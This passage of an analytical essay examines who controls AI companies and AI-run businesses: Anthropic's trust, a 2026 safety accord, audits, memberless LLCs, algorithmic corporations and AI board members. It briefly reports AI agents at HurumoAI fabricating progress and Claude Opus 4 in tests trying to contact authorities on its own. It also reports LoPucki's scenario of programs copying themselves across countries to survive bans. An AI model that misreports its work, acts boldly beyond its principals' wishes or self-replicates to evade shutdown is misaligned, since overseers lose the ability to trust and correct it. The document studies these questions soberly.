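The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to know about subjects such as AI safety and national security. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says there are meant to be five trustees. The founders each get one vote on how to use the Class F share. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can decide any general shareholder vote, even if every public investor disagrees.

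If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could not order Anthropic to hold it back. They also have no direct power to dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them with others who would overrule management. They would also need to learn about the danger in time, though they do not run the company day to day.

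Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it defended a similar override, then held by large majorities of shareholders, as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. An override is a sensible precaution against poor decisions by the trustees, but it may also protect management when the trustees are right to challenge it.

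The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story, describes other ways the plan insulates Anthropic from investors. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to choose board candidates, but the trust's control exempts Anthropic, which has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that chooses them. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, so replacing the board would take longer.

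Anthropic argues that without this arrangement, investors might push it to put profit before safety, and that its founders are especially well placed to look after its mission. It warns investors that it may delay or give up profitable opportunities. The trust has chosen directors, but as far as is publicly known, it has never removed one to stop something the managers wanted to do, so nobody can yet tell whether it would succeed where OpenAI's old board failed.

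### Audits and evaluators

Three newer checks would bring in people from outside the company. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

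This design would give the board committee both information and power. Managers would also have less control over what the board sees, because an outsider would report to the directors too. But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it doesn't create a common auditor or require a particular testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company could pick a lenient auditor, and nobody outside could make the committee act on a bad report. The text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

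Illinois already has a law, SB 315, that will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins (2026) puts the threshold at $500 million in revenue for the previous year. The auditor will check whether a developer follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) stresses that the audit measures companies against their own standards. A developer whose plan promises little could pass easily, though outsiders could read the plan and compare it with competitors' plans.

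Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes. Bad publicity or lost customer confidence might cost more than the fine. Even so, an annual audit is better at finding a pattern of neglect than at stopping a release that is a week away.

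Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a developer while it builds and tests its models. They could work faster because they wouldn't have to wait for the company's report when a test goes wrong. Amodei proposed them in his September essay and committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for its competitors. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

How much evaluators learn depends on what the company lets them see. Wijk and colleagues' short visit to OpenAI did not cover the earlier incidents in training. A permanent evaluator might see more, but would still need a way to get a decision changed. A developer could provide one by letting its evaluators report directly to a board committee and agreeing not to release a model until the committee has answered their objections in writing. The committee could still approve the release, but the directors could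 not claim they were unaware of the objections.

None of this would help the retailer's customers much. The accord and SB 315 are aimed at companies that build the most advanced models, and a system that wrongly refuses refunds is not a catastrophic risk. The customers' best hope is still that a manager looks through the records or a director asks to see them.

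## Could a company run with no person in charge?

Suppose AI agents replaced the retailer's managers and directors as well as its clerks, so that no person chose its suppliers, set its prices or approved its accounts. Whether the law would allow this depends largely on what kind of company it is.

### A company without members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American form of business. It protects its owners from its debts, as a corporation does, but gives them much more freedom to decide how to run it. The owners, legally called members, set the rules in a private contract called the operating agreement, and they don't need a board.

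Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks this freedom is enough to put a program in charge. He first suggested an LLC with no members in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), and he defends the idea in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). It takes four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
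3. She transfers the program, and any equipment it runs on, to the LLC.
4. She resigns as a member.

The program controls a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue. The program is still not a legal person, but for most business purposes the result is the same as if it were. It need not be intelligent, and could simply resell online storage. But it would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses it.

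### Would the courts accept it?

The main objection concerns the fourth step. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argued that courts would not let an LLC carry on once its last member had left. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the same statute describes situations in which an LLC survives for a time without members, so the definition cannot rule that out. Under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but he reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even after an LLC dissolves, winding it up can take years.

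Scherer also thought courts would find the result absurd. Bayern asks courts to imagine that a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and that the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It isn't clear what law the neighbours could sue under, or who should get the house if they won.

Bayern's argument about the house is convincing, but his argument about the statutes is less so. A rule that allows a company to have no owner while it finds a new one does not clearly allow it to go without one forever. Bayern is also predicting what judges would do.

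A founder could avoid this dispute by setting up two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then leaving both. Each LLC would still have a member. Alternatively, she could keep human members but make them powerless. She pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join and requires 990 of them to agree to any change. She then pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no, which leaves at most 980 votes in favour.

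Only one state would have to accept such a company, because other states normally leave its internal affairs to the law of the state that registered it. They could still regulate it, sue it or tax it. Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Wyoming's law, as passed in 2021, let an algorithm manage an LLC only if its software could be updated, which would allow someone to correct it.

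### Why criminals might want one

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that an LLC can last without members but accepts that the pair of LLCs would work. He thinks such companies would be dangerous and would do best in crime. Ransomware can collect payment in bitcoin, but it cannot easily rent a building or open a bank account without an identity. A company would give it a lawful and familiar one, and could send a different employee to every meeting, whereas a false human identity is illegal and may be exposed.

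Bayern had argued that this adds little, because a program can already do all of it with the help of one willing person. LoPucki gives three reasons why the person matters. Almost any human controller would stop short of complete ruthlessness. He can also go to prison, and his friends and relatives can put pressure on him. And nobody can copy him, whereas a program could form a new company in as little as an hour and install a copy of itself there. LoPucki imagines that ten governments are each 90 per cent likely to ban such companies. If a program had a copy in every country, one copy would be expected to survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be about 65 per cent.

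The founder may also benefit from giving up control. Suppose she tells the program to make as much money as possible, and it later arranges a fraud. Prosecutors might fail to prove that she intended the fraud and have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessness.

A program that controls a company still needs servers, electricity and usually a bank, and the police can cut these off if they know where to look. LoPucki's strongest point is therefore that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

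### AI managers and human owners

LoPucki wanted to keep algorithms from controlling companies, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that the law create a type of company for AIs to run. Its argument starts from the problem that when dozens of AI agents work on a task, copying themselves and hiring others, a victim may be unable to tell which of them caused the harm or whom they were working for.

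Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would have human owners whom the authorities could identify. It could own money, equipment and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. The owners would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and nothing would count as the company's act without it. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AI agents, much as a chief executive lets a buyer spend up to a certain amount. An investigator could then trace any authorised act to the company and its owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

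Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence AI managers directly, because owners cannot foresee or watch everything those managers do. An AI manager needs money and computing power whatever its goal is. If the company has to pay damages, the manager has less of both to use, so it has a reason to take precautions even if it cares nothing for the law or the victims.

This works only if the company has enough to lose. Suppose an AI-run delivery firm can spend 30,000 a year on brake checks that remove a 5 per cent annual risk of a crash causing 2 million of damage. The checks are worthwhile because they prevent an average of 100,000 of damage a year. But a firm with assets of only 200,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from a crash is 10,000 a year. A manager that cared only about the firm's resources would skip the checks unless the firm had more than 600,000. Human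 managers of small firms have the same incentive, but they may also worry about prison or killing someone.

Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to share control only with AI agents that have similar goals, because others might waste the company's resources. Companies that chose badly would run out of money, so the survivors would act consistently and generally share the goals of their top AI managers. List regards group agents as a special case of AI, and an A-corp could be a group agent whose members are all machines.

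The owners choose the first AI manager, but the company may then pursue goals they neither chose nor share. At the garages that oversell brake pads, this would be a fault for the family to correct. In an A-corp it is expected, and the law would try to make the company's conduct acceptable by making harm expensive. That might be enough for a delivery firm, because a court can count its accidents. It would work less well where harm is hard to prove or spread thinly over many people, as with a refund system that stalls polite customers.

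LoPucki would object that such companies could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could deny companies that did not comply access to American customers and computing power. Denying access would require far more cooperation from cloud providers and other governments than registering a company does.

### When nobody knows who owns the software

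An A-corp has an identifiable owner by law, but some programs may lose theirs. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a newsletter that a program compiles, sends out and charges for. If the record of its ownership disappeared, the program could keep collecting subscriptions and paying for its servers. Someone might also make a program ownerless on purpose. A program that prepared tax returns could undercut its competitors if nobody could tax its own profits.

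Fagan thinks old property rules can deal with this. If investigators can trace a program to its creator, or to a server that only one person uses, that person should own it. If it runs on a large cloud service and they cannot trace it, the first person to gain access and take custody should become its owner, and therefore responsible for its taxes. If a program is not worth owning, the government or a charity could pay a bounty for capturing it.

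This would put a person back in charge without anyone having to decide whether the program deserves rights. But it would reward people for breaking into software that looks abandoned. A court would need a reliable way to tell an ownerless program from one whose owner values privacy, and that owner may not appear until someone has taken the program.

### AI systems on the board

Corporations are less flexible than LLCs. Delaware's statute requires every board member to be human. Britain allows a company to be a director of another company, but each company must have at least one human director. Germany requires company managers to be human. Under any of these rules, an AI system cannot lawfully be a director, even if a company calls it one.

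LoPucki found a possible way round the rule in Delaware, where the certificate of incorporation can let someone other than a board manage the corporation. He registered BA 230 Corporation under a certificate that gave it no board and made an LLC its manager. The state accepted the filing, which supports his reading but doesn't carry the authority of a court ruling.

Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, would let AI systems manage some businesses openly. His argument applies to a future AI with self-awareness and general intelligence, which he thinks the law could recognise as a person, as it did with companies. He would let such an AI manage a business only if it created more value as a manager than as a tool. Even then, he would not let it manage corporations, because they are larger and can do more harm to outsiders. It could manage private partnerships and LLCs, where the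 law already lets one company manage another. Rhee would also require federal registration, rules for removing an AI manager, and enough capital to justify limited liability. A high enough capital requirement would give the delivery firm a financial reason to check its brakes.

Companies have announced AI directors and executives for more than a decade. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had put a program called VITAL on its board. The program analysed possible investments, and the firm's human directors treated it as an observer. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named an AI system called Tang Yu rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. International Holding Company, a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, added an AI observer to its board in 2024, which Fagan describes as an experiment in using AI to observe how the board behaves. Kazakhstan's sovereign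 wealth fund went further in October 2025, when it said an AI system called SKAI would have a vote.

An observer can influence a meeting but has no vote and none of a director's legal duties. Even an AI system with a vote has little power if the other directors can overrule it or switch it off. These announcements are good publicity and show that boards want AI advice, but they don't show that a company has handed over legal control.

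An AI system is more likely to run a corporation through directors who sign whatever it recommends. British directors must exercise independent judgment, so one who never read the recommendations would be in breach of duty, but somebody would have to notice the breach. Agencies already supply people who lend their names to the boards of companies they know little about. A rule that directors must be human guarantees that there is a person to sue, even though an AI system may have made the decision.

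### Businesses advertised as having no staff

Businesses said to run themselves usually have people involved. People restocked the shelves in Anthropic's AI-run shop, for example. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI, a company whose employees and executives were all AI agents, but he set it up and gave it instructions. He found that the agents made up progress. When he joked about a company outing, they kept planning it among themselves until they had used up the credit he had paid for.

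The DAO, an earlier attempt that used no language models, was an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. It raised about $150 million in 2016. It had no managers, and its investors voted on what its code should do. Within weeks someone exploited a flaw in the code to take about a third of the money. The code could not undo this, so Ethereum's developers and users agreed to rewrite the network's records.

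A business with no managers can still be sued. The founders of a trading platform transferred control of it to an organisation called Ooki DAO, whose members voted with digital tokens, and suggested that this would put it beyond regulators' reach. An American regulator sued Ooki DAO and served the papers through a chat box on its website. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in 2023 a judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut the site down. Bayern had warned that a program without a lawyer might lose a case in this way.

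### People who can refuse

A company that replaced everyone would also lose a restraint that doesn't come from law. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI systems take over this work, institutions can ignore people's wishes more easily. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, since each company may simply be trying to keep up with its competitors.

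When the retailer did away with its clerks, it lost some of this restraint, because any of them might have objected to stalling polite customers. A few objectors can be enough to stop a company. Theranos, an American company that sold unreliable blood tests, had hundreds of employees. Most kept quiet, but a few, including Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, went to regulators and the press, and the company collapsed.

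One can reply that staff are a poor safeguard. At Wells Fargo, an American bank with demanding sales targets, employees opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over several years while the practice continued, and some employees said they were fired for reporting it. Staff can also use their power to oppose restraint, as OpenAI's staff did when they forced Sam Altman's return.

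Developers can train software to refuse instructions, and software doesn't depend on a salary. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report apparent fraud to the authorities when it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. Anthropic had not set out to build a model that would do this, and few companies would knowingly buy one. However, the older models that Köbis and colleagues tested refused to cheat much less often than people did.

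Even a model that refused as often as a person would be a weaker check, because its copies tend to agree. Suppose each of the retailer's forty clerks has a 5 per cent chance of reporting an order to stall polite customers. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87 per cent. Forty copies of one model, with the same instructions and information, may all report it or all stay silent, so the chance could be as low as 5 per cent. Real clerks influence one another, and fear can silence a whole office, so 87 per cent is too high. But a developer can change every copy of a model in one update, and a company normally has no such way to change its clerks' sense of right and wrong.

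Software that refuses is therefore a useful safeguard, but whoever trains it decides what it refuses. Using models from several developers would restore some of the variety at a retailer. So would keeping a few people in jobs where they could see what the company was doing and stop it, provided the company couldn't easily punish them.

### How to think about such companies

In *Corporate Agency and Possible Futures* (2019), the philosopher Tim Mulgan asks which account of companies would be most useful to people who have to live among companies much more powerful than today's. He considers "broken" futures, with too few resources to meet everyone's basic needs, and "digital" ones, in which machines have taken over much of what people do. He wants to leave future people with ideas that would help them avoid domination by companies with no regard for human beings.

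Quinton thought companies are nothing more than their people, which would leave little to say about a company that had none. But anyone who counts every sufficiently rational company as a full moral person may have to accept that an AI-run retailer has a claim to fair treatment, and perhaps to survival, that competes with its customers' claims. To avoid this, Mulgan counts a company as a full moral person, if at all, only when it is made up of full moral persons.

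Under that rule, people could recognise that a company run by software has goals, and take precautions against it, without owing it anything for its own sake. But some AI systems might one day be moral persons, and a company made up of them could then qualify. Until then, a government that dissolved an AI-run company would have to consider its customers, creditors and human owners, but not the company's goal of continuing to exist.
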